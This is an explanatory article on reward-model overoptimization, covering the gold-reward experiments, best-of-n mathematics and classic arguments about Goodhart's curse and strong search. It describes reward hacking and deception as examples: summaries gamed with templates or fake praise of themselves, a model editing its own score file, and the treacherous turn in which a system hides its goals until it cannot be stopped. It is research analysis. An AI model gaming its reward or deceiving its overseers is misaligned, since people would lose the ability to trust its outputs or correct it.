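# Falling average quality and new kinds of failure when AI systems are optimized against a proxy

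## What are the two claims, and how do they differ?

Engineers often train or steer a machine-learning system with a proxy score because what they care about is too slow or too costly to measure on every output. The score is wrong for some outputs. Two claims about AI systems build on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The first claim, which comes from experiments on language models, is that when researchers optimize harder against an imperfect score, the average quality of the outputs often rises at first and then falls. The second claim is older and comes from writing about the risks of advanced AI. It is that a strong enough search for high scores turns failures that used to be rare, and that differ in kind from ordinary mistakes, into the usual result. This claim is about the kind of output, not the average quality. Evidence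 for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for the other, and a running example of a model that writes summaries shows why that can be a mistake.

### A model that writes summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI built a language model that summarizes Reddit posts in a sentence or two. Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary, so they paid labelers to read a post with two summaries and pick the better one. They released 64,832 of these comparisons. They then trained a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict the labelers' picks.

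A reward model takes a post and a summary and returns one number. Training adjusts the model until the gap between two summaries' numbers matches the odds of a labeler's choice:

probability that a labeler prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A gap of 0 predicts that labelers will pick each summary equally often. A gap of 1 predicts that they will pick the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%.

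That number is the *proxy reward*, the imperfect score that the summarizer's builders optimize. Its flaws can be specific. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger of the two main reward models scored the improved version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while human evaluators preferred it about 76% of the time. The smaller model gave a summary a higher score about two times in three when the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end, even though the posts came from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice.

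Testing whether a higher proxy reward really brings better summaries requires an independent judge. Stiennon and colleagues used people, but people are expensive and a detailed curve takes many judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. Its score, the *gold reward*, stands in for true quality. The gold reward also provides the comparisons used to train the proxy, and nobody optimizes against it. It is still only a model's score, and as Gao and colleagues point out, their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, such as a labeler's preference for an answer that merely looks right.

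### Two ways of pushing on the score

The simplest way to use a reward model does not change the summarizer. In *best-of-n*, the *starting model* (the model before any optimization against the proxy) writes n summaries of the same post, and the user keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n means stronger optimization against the proxy.

Researchers usually express the size of the push as a *KL divergence*, which measures how far the optimized system's distribution of outputs has moved from the starting model's. Take an output from the optimized system, work out how many times likelier it is there than under the starting model, take the natural logarithm of that ratio, and average over many outputs. The result is in units called nats, and it is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n the standard formula is

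KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from the distribution of the highest of n draws. Let u be a summary's place when all the starting model's possible summaries are ranked by proxy reward, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The best of n draws lands below u only if all n draws do, which has probability u^n. Best-of-n therefore makes a summary at place u about n·u^(n−1) times as likely as before, and averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected summaries gives the formula. For n = 1,000 it comes to 6.91 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats. Because the distance grows only logarithmically with n, Gao and colleagues had to go up to n = 60,000 to reach 10 nats.

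Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. However large n gets, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same answer twice. That is probably a fair assumption for free-form text at moderate n, but a poor one for multiple-choice answers.

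Reinforcement learning changes the summarizer. The model writes several summaries, the reward model scores them, and training then makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical report on this kind of training, stresses that the model learns from its own graded attempts and so can stumble on a strategy that no human demonstration contained. To keep the summarizer near its starting point, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to the log-ratio inside the KL divergence. A smaller penalty lets the summarizer move further from that starting point.

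*Optimization pressure*, meaning how strongly a system is optimized against the proxy, can be measured by n, KL divergence, the number of training steps, or the proxy reward reached. These measures are not interchangeable. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable effect, and they warn against using KL to compare the two methods.

### The claim about average quality

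Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers with different amounts of optimization against an early version of their reward model, then asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the proxy reward was anti-correlated with human preference. Gao and colleagues later measured the same rise and fall in detail with a gold reward model. *Overoptimization* refers to the falling part, where proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls.

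The pattern also occurs in newer models and with proxies other than learned reward models. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Its gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while its proxy score kept climbing to 72%.

All of this concerns one number, averaged over many prompts and outputs. We can't tell from that average what the bad outputs look like or whether they resemble one another.

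### The claim about kinds of failure

The classic claim about strong search concerns the highest-scoring outputs. A weak search chooses among ordinary summaries, and the highest-scoring of those is probably good. A stronger search covers more candidates, including some that no person would write. If one of these outscores every good summary, a search strong enough to find it will return it, and will do so for post after post.

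A *failure type* is a class of bad outputs that share a mechanism, and its *base rate* is its share of the starting model's outputs. Padding a summary to make it longer is one type. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes another, apologizing to score well, which worked because a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Both are cases of *reward hacking*, getting a high proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A type becomes the *dominant failure* when it makes up more than half of all outputs at a given optimization pressure. In these terms, the classic claim is that some failure type with a tiny base rate becomes dominant once the pressure is high enough.

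The summarization work contains a small example of what that might look like. Stiennon and colleagues printed eight summaries from a heavily overoptimized model. The posts cover varied subjects, including gymnastics, a broken fridge and a secretive girlfriend, but all eight summaries follow one template, in which somebody does something "despite" something else, followed by three question marks, the misspelled phrase "negatively effecting", and a plea ending in "pls" or "halp". A plot of labeler preference shows that these summaries were bad, but one has to read them to see that they were bad in the same way. Eight samples are too few to show how common the template was, and the failure is mild, since the summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

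### Ten summaries, before and after

A made-up example shows the difference between the two claims more clearly. Suppose the gold reward runs from 1 to 7, like the scale Stiennon's labelers used to rate quality, and the starting model writes ten summaries that each score 6. Somebody then optimizes the model against the proxy, and one of two things happens.

| | Summaries 1 to 9 | Summary 10 | Average |
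|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 6 each | 6 | 6.0 |
| After: everything slightly worse | 5.5 each | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| After: one failure of a new kind | 6 each | 1 | 5.5 |

In the middle row, every summary has become a little wordier. In the bottom row, nine summaries are as good as before, but the tenth contains no summary, only a sentence claiming that expert reviewers rated it perfect, which earns a high proxy reward. Average quality is the same in both rows, so an experimenter who records only the average would not see the difference.

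The practical difference is large. If every summary is slightly worse, each reader loses a little, and optimizing less would probably restore the lost quality. Nine readers in ten notice nothing when one summary in ten is a fake, and the concern is whether fakes will become more common. One in ten is not yet a dominant failure. But if the boast outscores every honest summary, a larger n will select it more often, and the current average gives little warning of how fast its share will grow.

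The average doesn't have to fall, either. If the nine good summaries had improved to 7 while the tenth dropped to 1, the average would have risen to 6.4. Something close to this happened in a robotics experiment. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model that scored camera images. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, and the rate at which the robot failed by opening a different drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Both increases replaced attempts that had previously achieved little. When the researchers instead based the reward on the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures barely changed. The flaw in the reward model was therefore responsible for the increase in wrong-drawer failures, which the success rate alone would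 not have revealed.

Neither claim implies the other. Average quality can rise and then fall because every output gets worse, without any new kind of failure. A new kind of failure can also develop while the average is still rising. Both claims can be true of the same system.

### What "new" can mean

The classic claim is about failures that the starting model does not normally produce. A failure can fit this description in at least three ways, each of which requires different evidence.

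Optimization can make a rare failure common just by changing how often existing behaviors occur. In a second task, Luo and colleagues had the robot stack one particular cube on a block. In one arrangement of the objects, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. This is a dominant failure by the definition above, although at 20% it was not rare before training. The frequency of useful skills can shift too. In the training runs behind *What Broke & Why*, first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three.

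Alternatively, the failure may be one that no feasible sample of the starting model's outputs would contain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, drew 8,192 responses to each evaluation prompt. A failure with a base rate of one in a million would still be absent from a sample of that size more than 99% of the time. Reinforcement learning might still reach such a failure, because each update changes what the model tries next. The best illustrations so far concern skills rather than failures, but the update responds only to the score, so failures could arise the same way. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) reports an early run in which a model went from zero success at planning chemical syntheses to correct answers by trial and error. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compares models before and after reinforcement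 learning, allowing up to 512 attempts per problem. The starting model never caught up with its trained successor if it had learned the component skills separately, but it drew level within 32 attempts if it had already practiced the combined task. The paper takes the lasting gap as proof of a new ability. That may be right, but 512 attempts are too few to distinguish a success rate of one in ten thousand from a rate of zero. What training discovers also depends partly on luck. According to *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), the outcome in its artificial test world depended on how many groups of attempts could be expected to contain a success with the new behavior, and near the threshold single runs could mislead in either direction.

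Finally, the failure may be impossible for the starting model. This is seldom strictly true of text, since a language model ordinarily gives every string of words some probability, however small, but it does apply to the effects that text can have. A summarizer with no access to the file that holds its scores cannot alter them, whatever it writes, but the same model might be able to if it had a file-editing tool. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) similarly distinguishes amplifying behaviors that are rare but within reach from cases that need new information, tools or learning processes.

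The relevant experiments depend on which meaning is intended. Best-of-n returns only outputs that the starting model wrote, so it cannot produce a failure that was impossible for that model. It also cannot make any output more than n times as likely as before. At n = 1,000, a failure with a base rate of one in a million will appear in at most one in a thousand selected answers, even if it has the highest proxy reward.

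## What exactly does the classic argument say about strong search?

The classic argument comes mainly from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and a set of articles on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and others wrote the articles. Bostrom and the Arbital writers asked what a very capable AI system would do if its builders got its goal slightly wrong. They reasoned mostly from thought experiments and coined several overlapping names for what might go wrong.

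### Selecting for errors

The Arbital articles write U for the score that a system optimizes and V for what people really value. U is a proxy reward, and V is the true quality that a gold reward stands in for. *Goodhart's curse* is the tendency of a search for high U to select options where U is higher than V.

The curse combines Goodhart's law with a statistical effect that also occurs in auctions. Suppose an item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids $10 plus or minus a random error. The bids are right on average, but the highest bid wins, so the winner has probably overpaid. Similarly, someone who picks the best-looking of many options has probably overestimated its value, even if each estimate is unbiased.

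The problem gets much worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of a choice among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of $100. The best-looking good action will usually seem to be worth about $12. Each bad action has about a 37% chance of seeming better than that, so at least one will about 90% of the time. The chooser will therefore usually lose $20, even though none of the estimates is biased.

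Yudkowsky expected the curse to get worse as AI systems became more capable, because a system that considers more options has more chances to find one with an inflated score. This can happen without any ill will, because selecting for high scores also favors inflated ones.

The article accepts that some errors would be removed if the system treated U as an uncertain estimate of V, so that it distrusted very high scores and kept learning from people. But somebody has to write the rule by which the system learns about V, and if that rule is wrong, a strong search will favor options where it is wrong. In the article's example, programmers define human values by reference to human brains. At first the system knows little about brains, so it treats a person shouting "stop" as useful information. Later it scans a brain in detail and works out that, under the programmers' definition, the best action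 is to give people heroin. Once it is no longer uncertain about brains, it has nothing left to learn from the shouting and no reason to be cautious, even though the definition is still wrong.

According to the article, nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions under which the curse applies, and in some cases it does no harm. Alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant pointed out that if the proxy and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, picking the highest proxy score is still the best way to get high quality. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 1,000 options by proxy score is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy and 1.6 above it on quality. For the best of a million, the figures are 4.9 and 2.4. The gap widens with more search, but average quality keeps rising. Whether strong search on an imperfect proxy leads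 to disaster therefore depends on how the errors are distributed, and in particular on whether some bad options have very large errors.

### Strange extremes

Yudkowsky expected such options because of *edge instantiation*, his hypothesis that, for most goals people might write down or teach, the highest-scoring solution is a weird extreme. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* traces the standard example to Bill Hibbard, who wanted AI systems to make people happy. He suggested giving them the goal of making humans smile, which they could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill the reachable universe with microscopic smiley faces. More faces fit if each one is smaller, so a system that maximizes their number will also minimize their size.

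The article credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the features left out of the score to extreme values. This is a stronger claim than saying that instructions are ambiguous. A system that picked at random among all the things that could count as a smile might occasionally surprise its builders, but one that picks the highest-scoring option will produce strange results systematically.

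Simple patches may only replace one failure with another. Suppose somebody tells a robot to fill a cauldron, and it floods the workshop because its score rises with the amount of water. The programmers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds other machines to carry the water. They then give full marks for any cauldron holding at least four buckets of water. The robot still builds machines to refill it, because that raises the probability of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99%. The hypothesis is that most simple fixes will fail like this, though Yudkowsky did not claim that the problem is unsolvable.

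Two assumptions support the hypothesis. One is the *orthogonality thesis*, that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, so greater intelligence does not bring better goals. The other is that human values are too complicated to write down in a short formula. If they were simple, somebody could specify them completely, and the most extreme solution would be the one people wanted.

Bostrom calls this kind of failure *perverse instantiation*, in which the system satisfies its goal as specified but violates what the programmers intended. A commentary on his book from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies repeats one of his examples, in which a system told to make people smile paralyzes their facial muscles into a permanent grin. A person given the same instruction would think of telling jokes, but an AI system might lack the human habits of thought that make methods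 like paralysis hard to think of.

According to *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom says that such an intelligent system would understand what its programmers meant. But its goal is to produce smiles, and knowing that the programmers wanted something else does not change that goal.

### Surprises after testing

Builders might hope to catch these failures by thinking ahead, or by testing. Two more of Yudkowsky's terms describe how each could go wrong.

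An *unforeseen maximum* is a high-scoring option that the programmer did not think of. Yudkowsky, in *Unforeseen maximum*, recalls a 2009 talk by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed that an AI should maximize how much better it gets at compressing its sensory data. Schmidhuber expected this to lead to science and art, since both involve finding patterns. Yudkowsky answered that the system would do better to build a device that encrypts long runs of ones or zeros and then reveals the key. The data look random until the key arrives, and then they compress to almost nothing. In symbols:

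U(encrypt, then reveal the key) > U(art and science)

V(encrypt, then reveal the key) < V(art and science)

Even if Schmidhuber was right that art and science score highest among the options he had considered, the system would consider others, which might score higher.

A *context disaster* has the same form, but it concerns observed behavior. A system works well during development, then becomes more capable, and its operation starts to do harm. A weak system that maximizes smiles can get them only by being useful to its users. A stronger one might have the option of giving people drugs. Arbital's *Context disaster* expresses this by comparing a narrow set of options with a wide one, where zero is the value of never running the system:

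V(the option in the narrow set with the highest U) > 0

V(the option in the wide set with the highest U) < 0

The scoring rule is the same in both lines, and only the set of options has grown. The article also gives two other ways in which good early behavior could mislead. In one, which Bostrom calls a *treacherous turn*, the system knows that its goals differ from those of its programmers and behaves well until they can no longer stop it. In the other, heavier computation makes some part of the system run in a way it never ran before.

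These routes require very different things of the system. A treacherous turn requires a model of the programmers, a goal that reaches far into the future and an ability to deceive. A wider set of options requires none of these, and even best-of-n can widen the set. Experiments with best-of-n can therefore test whether new options bring new failures, but they can't test for a treacherous turn.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

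*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization can break the link between a proxy and a goal. Gao and colleagues later used these categories to interpret their gold-reward curves. The categories differ in whether they imply that failures will grow gradually or change in kind.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of random error. In the simplest model, the proxy M is the goal G plus normally distributed noise, so selecting for high M also selects for positive noise. If quality is also normally distributed and varies as much as the noise, an output that scores 4 points above average on the proxy will on average be 2 points better than average, and one that scores 8 points above will be 4 points better. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. In this simple model, quality keeps rising with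 the proxy score, but the gap between them gradually widens. When the noise is uneven, as with the ten actions, the search can switch from one group of options to another.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches outputs unlike those on which people observed the link between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two cases, which lead to different predictions. In the first, the proxy is a simplification that works well only over the range people have seen. Suppose x units of added detail improve a summary by x − 0.05x² points. Someone who has only seen summaries with up to one added unit will find that quality rises almost in proportion to detail, and might use x as the proxy. Optimizing x then raises the improvement to a peak of 5 points at x = 10 and brings it back to zero at x = 20. Average quality rises and falls smoothly, and the only thing wrong with the later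 summaries is that they are too long.

In the other extremal case, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes at some threshold. A wind gauge may read too low at speeds above those it was built for, so the usual link between the reading and the damage no longer holds. The model has G = M + x below the threshold and G = M + y above it. If y is much lower than x, quality drops suddenly when selection crosses the threshold. This variant is closest to edge instantiation and context disasters, and it predicts a new kind of failure.

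*Causal* Goodhart requires someone to intervene as well as select. If a teacher trains students in general test-taking skills, scores on one test gradually become a weaker guide to scores on another. If the teacher changes the grades, the grades stop measuring learning at all. A model that edits the file holding its own scores would be doing the same thing, which is a different kind of failure from writing a slightly wordy summary.

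*Adversarial* Goodhart involves an agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the possibly legendary story of colonial India, where the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Breeding snakes is a different kind of behavior from hunting them, but an adversary can also make an existing error a little worse, so this variant doesn't predict one particular pattern. It makes early warning less reliable, because an adversary can choose when to act and may have a reason to wait.

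So the classic claim follows from Goodhart's law only if there is also a threshold, a new way to interfere with the score, an adversary, or errors that are far larger for some bad options than for good ones.

### Six premises

The full claim, that a strong enough search will usually return a severe failure of a new kind and that people will have had little warning, depends on six premises:

1. Some bad outputs have a high proxy reward.
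2. At least one of them scores higher than every good output.
3. The optimizer can reach it.
4. It differs in kind from the failures that people have already seen.
5. The system's earlier behavior gives little warning of it.
6. The failure is severe.

There is little doubt that bad outputs can score well on learned reward models. Stiennon and colleagues raised scores by adding an irrelevant question to a summary. It is harder to show that a bad output scores higher than every good one. Arbital notes that making people truly happy would also produce more smiles than usual, but perhaps only a tiny fraction of the number in a universe of microscopic smiling faces. That gap exists because the number of smiles has no practical ceiling. If a score does have a ceiling, such as passing all the tests in a programming task, an honest solution can tie with a cheat. The cheat then has no scoring advantage,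 though the search may still find it first if cheating is easier.

The optimizer's ability to reach the bad output depends on the method, as the limits of best-of-n show, and on what the system can do. For example, no current summarizer can turn matter into smiley faces. A new kind of failure also need not be a surprise. If it appears first in one output in a thousand and then in one in a hundred, people who inspect enough outputs will notice it before it becomes common.

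The severity of a failure is a separate question. The template summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' overoptimized model were a mild failure. A model that fakes expert praise could satisfy the first five premises and waste only a few seconds of each reader's time. The disasters in the classic texts are so large because the systems have enormous power and because the writers value much that the systems' goals leave out. *Losing the Future*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, even says that galaxies full of tiny brains feeling maximum pleasure would probably be a tragedy compared with the varied future they would replace. Experiments on reward models can't settle that judgment, but they can test the premises about search without doing so.

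### From conceivable to expected

The thought experiments show that such failures are conceivable. Critics object that to expect them, you have to assume a system that searches very widely and nearly always takes the best-scoring option it can find. Bostrom makes part of this assumption openly when he discusses how a programmer might give an AI a good goal. He uses the "framework of a utility-maximizing agent", an agent that always does whatever it expects to score highest on one consistent measure of value.

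Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that physical systems can only approximate this, some much more closely than others, because the computation is intractable. She imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably, but no part of it searches for new ways to get a tidy house, so there is no reason to expect it to find strange ones. Grace also doubts that the market will push AI systems all the way toward maximization. If maximizers cause expensive side effects, customers will want something less extreme, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

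Her other main objection concerns how wrong a learned goal is likely to be. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, since a future designed without regard for boredom might consist of one excellent moment repeated forever. Grace replies that one could call human faces fragile too, since a face without a nose looks wrong, yet image generators that learned from photographs almost never leave out the nose. People writing a list from memory can forget a whole component, but a system that learns from many examples makes smaller errors. Nobody knows how small those errors need to be.

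The comparison with faces fits systems that imitate better than systems that search. An image generator produces typical faces. The classic argument is about something more like searching all possible images for the one that a face detector scores highest, and that image might not look like a face at all. A commenter on Arbital's article compares Goodhart's curse to *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has adjusted until a neural network misjudges them. Current language models first learn to imitate text, and many of them then undergo reinforcement learning against a score. Both descriptions therefore apply in part, and much of the disagreement is about how far reinforcement learning moves a model away from typical outputs.

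Yudkowsky had also anticipated the objection that real systems are not full maximizers. Arbital describes a system that accepts any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of filling the cauldron. Flooding the workshop passes this test, and so does adding four buckets and stopping. The system might still choose the flood if the component that suggests plans ranks them by something else, such as how little disk space they take up. A modest overall goal therefore doesn't guarantee modest behavior, because one strongly optimizing stage could be enough to cause the flood. But this is another example of what could happen, and it doesn't show how often such a stage would favor the flood.

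Grace describes her points as gaps that somebody may be able to fill. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, think that existing work has filled some of them and that the rest disappear if the argument is stated slightly differently. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* looks through her list for reasons to change its author's initial view, which was that it is likely that superhuman systems will have goals, that the goals will be bad, and that the systems will be able to overpower humanity. Much of this exchange is about AI risk as a whole, so a person could accept Grace's doubts about maximizers and still expect reinforcement learning to find odd exploits in a reward model, or could reject her doubts and think that such exploits will stay harmless.

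Another critic, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, discussed the classic arguments in an interview, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He questioned the "brain in a box" picture, in which a very capable system arrives suddenly in a world that has seen nothing like it. His objection to the premise about warning is that if progress is smoother than that, people will probably meet milder versions of a problem first and have time to work on it. The idea of a context disaster offers a partial reply. A small gain in ability can bring one new option within reach, and if that option has the highest score, behavior can change abruptly even though ability is improving smoothly. Smooth progress still gives people more chances to check how the system behaves.

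### What can good behavior count against?

The classic argument predicts that the worst failures will occur in systems stronger than any yet tested, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. The philosopher John Danaher raised this problem through what he called the safety test objection, which holds that careful tests in a constrained environment should show whether an AI is safe before anyone releases it. Arbital replies that balls drawn from one barrel provide statistical guarantees about later draws from the same barrel, but not about draws from a different one. Tests of a weak system may likewise provide no guarantees about a strong one.

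Danaher worried that on this view no evidence could ever rule out a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky answered with an example in which someone is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion from you. On Tuesday you test them by repeatedly asking for five-dollar bills. An honest donor would hand them over, but so would a con man, so you learn almost nothing from the test. Yudkowsky allows for other evidence, such as a tamper-proof record of a system's thoughts that would capture its first intention to hide anything.

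The reply is persuasive only for a system that understands the test and has a reason to pass it. A best-of-n procedure does not hold back its highest-scoring output to look safe, so good summaries at n = 1,000 are real evidence about what the starting model and the reward model produce together at that n. It is unclear how far this evidence extends to larger n.

This depends on how definite the prediction is, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that a new kind of failure will become dominant at some n up to a trillion. They have no idea where, so they consider each of the twelve tenfold increases in n equally likely to bring it about. Tests up to a million cover six of the twelve, so if they find nothing, the probability should fall from one half to one third. If the person instead expected the failure only between ten billion and a trillion, the same tests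 would leave the probability at one half, because good results up to a million would be expected whether or not the failure appears later.

The second view is legitimate, but anyone who holds that good behavior at n = 1,000 doesn't count against their prediction must also accept that bad behavior there doesn't count for it. By the rules of probability, confidence before a test must equal the average of the possible confidences after it, weighted by how likely each result is. If a strange exploit in a current model would make someone more confident in the classic claim, then a thorough search that finds no such exploit must make them less confident, though perhaps only slightly.

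Good behavior in weaker systems can therefore count against any version of the claim that predicts trouble at ordinary levels of optimization pressure, such as the view that every imperfect proxy breaks as soon as anyone optimizes it hard. Experiments on weaker systems can also test some of the supporting ideas. Yudkowsky predicted that when programmers block one bad solution, the next-best solution will often be a similar bad one. Engineers can check this when they patch a flaw in a reward model. If the next-best solution usually does what they intended, the prediction is wrong at that level of pressure, and anyone who still expects it to hold at higher levels needs to explain what would change.

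## What did the gold-reward experiments measure and find?

Most measurements of how average quality changes under optimization are still modeled on Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 experiment. Its formulas are simple enough to work through by hand, and the researchers were unusually open about what the experiment could not show.

### How the experiment worked

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as their gold model. OpenAI had already trained it on human preferences for InstructGPT, a language model that follows written instructions. A language model trained on human demonstrations wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model scored them. The researchers always labeled the higher-scoring answer as preferred, which made the labels more consistent than those from human labelers.

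The dataset contained 100,000 comparisons. The researchers held back 10% for testing and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000. They excluded two smaller proxies because these did little better than chance.

Next they optimized a starting model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that discourages large changes in any single update. As the optimization went on, they recorded the gold model's scores for the answers that the proxy favored.

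A reward model's scores have no natural zero, because adding 5 to all of them doesn't change how any two answers compare. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted the gold scores so that the starting model averaged 0, and rescaled them to a variance of 1. A gold score of 0.5 means the answers are on average half a standard deviation better than the starting model's. Each point on their curves is an average over many prompts.

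### Two formulas

KL divergence behaves roughly like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d. They found that these formulas fit the average gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

Here a and b are fitted numbers, which differ between the two methods and can depend on the proxy's size and training data. Roughly, a reflects how fast quality improves, and b reflects how strongly further optimization reduces that gain. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to that point. The researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra fitted number.

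The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2b·d, is zero. This happens at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). The gold score returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL of the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is a − b·log d − b. The score peaks at b·e^(a/b − 1) when d = e^(a/b − 1), then falls back to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is about 2.7 times the distance and 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

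As an illustration, take best-of-n with the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25:

| n | KL in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Most of the benefit arrives by n = 10. Someone who stopped at n = 1,000 would have seen a drop of only 5% from the peak and would have to rely on the formula for larger n. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.24, the formula for reinforcement learning would peak at about 1.08 at a KL of 20 nats and return to zero at about 148 nats.

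Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and report that the formula predicted the gold scores accurately. This is better evidence than a close fit to old data, because they could not have chosen the formula to fit the new results. They also extrapolated the reinforcement learning curves from low KL to high, but that was not an advance prediction in the same sense. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, even though its curves look simpler on the plots.

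The successful prediction is evidence against a sudden collapse in average quality between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000 in this set-up. But that sixtyfold increase in n raised d by only about 30%, so the prediction was tested over a fairly narrow range of d.

### What changed the curve

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. In the best-of-n experiments, both fitted numbers changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly following the logarithm of its parameter count. In the reinforcement learning experiments, one value of a worked for every size and only b changed. These trends made it possible to predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size.

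More training data also helped, though the effect was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

The size of the model being optimized had little effect on when or how much it exploited the proxy's mistakes, although a larger model might be expected to exploit them sooner. A 6-billion-parameter model started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much more capable models.

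The researchers also tested the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty made training settle at a smaller KL but didn't improve the gold score at any given KL, so it worked like stopping early. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold, because it raised the proxy reward at a given KL. The researchers warned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

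Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look more alike when gold score is plotted against proxy score than when it is plotted against KL. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score then peaked higher.

The formula also suggests why it helps to collect new labels during training. Suppose researchers train a new proxy k times and let the model move a distance of d/k against each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, each round earns (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)). Over k rounds, that comes to

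d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The gain compared with a single round is b·d·log k. This formula comes from a calculation under simplifying assumptions, not from an experiment, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail once the rounds became too short.

### Reading the coefficients

Gao and colleagues interpreted a and b using Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law. In the simple noise model of regressional Goodhart, a fixed share of every extra proxy point is real improvement:

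share = variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

Because proxy scores rise roughly in proportion to d, the researchers treated the difference between the proxy's slope and a as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They expected causal Goodhart to look similar. As an example of causal Goodhart, a proxy may learn to reward length because informative answers tend to be longer. Optimization then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

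The share of real improvement is never negative, so it cannot explain the fall. The explanation must be either noise with a different distribution or a different variant of Goodhart's law. Gao and colleagues associated b mainly with extremal Goodhart, the effect of answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. On this reading, b is smaller for larger proxies because they score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

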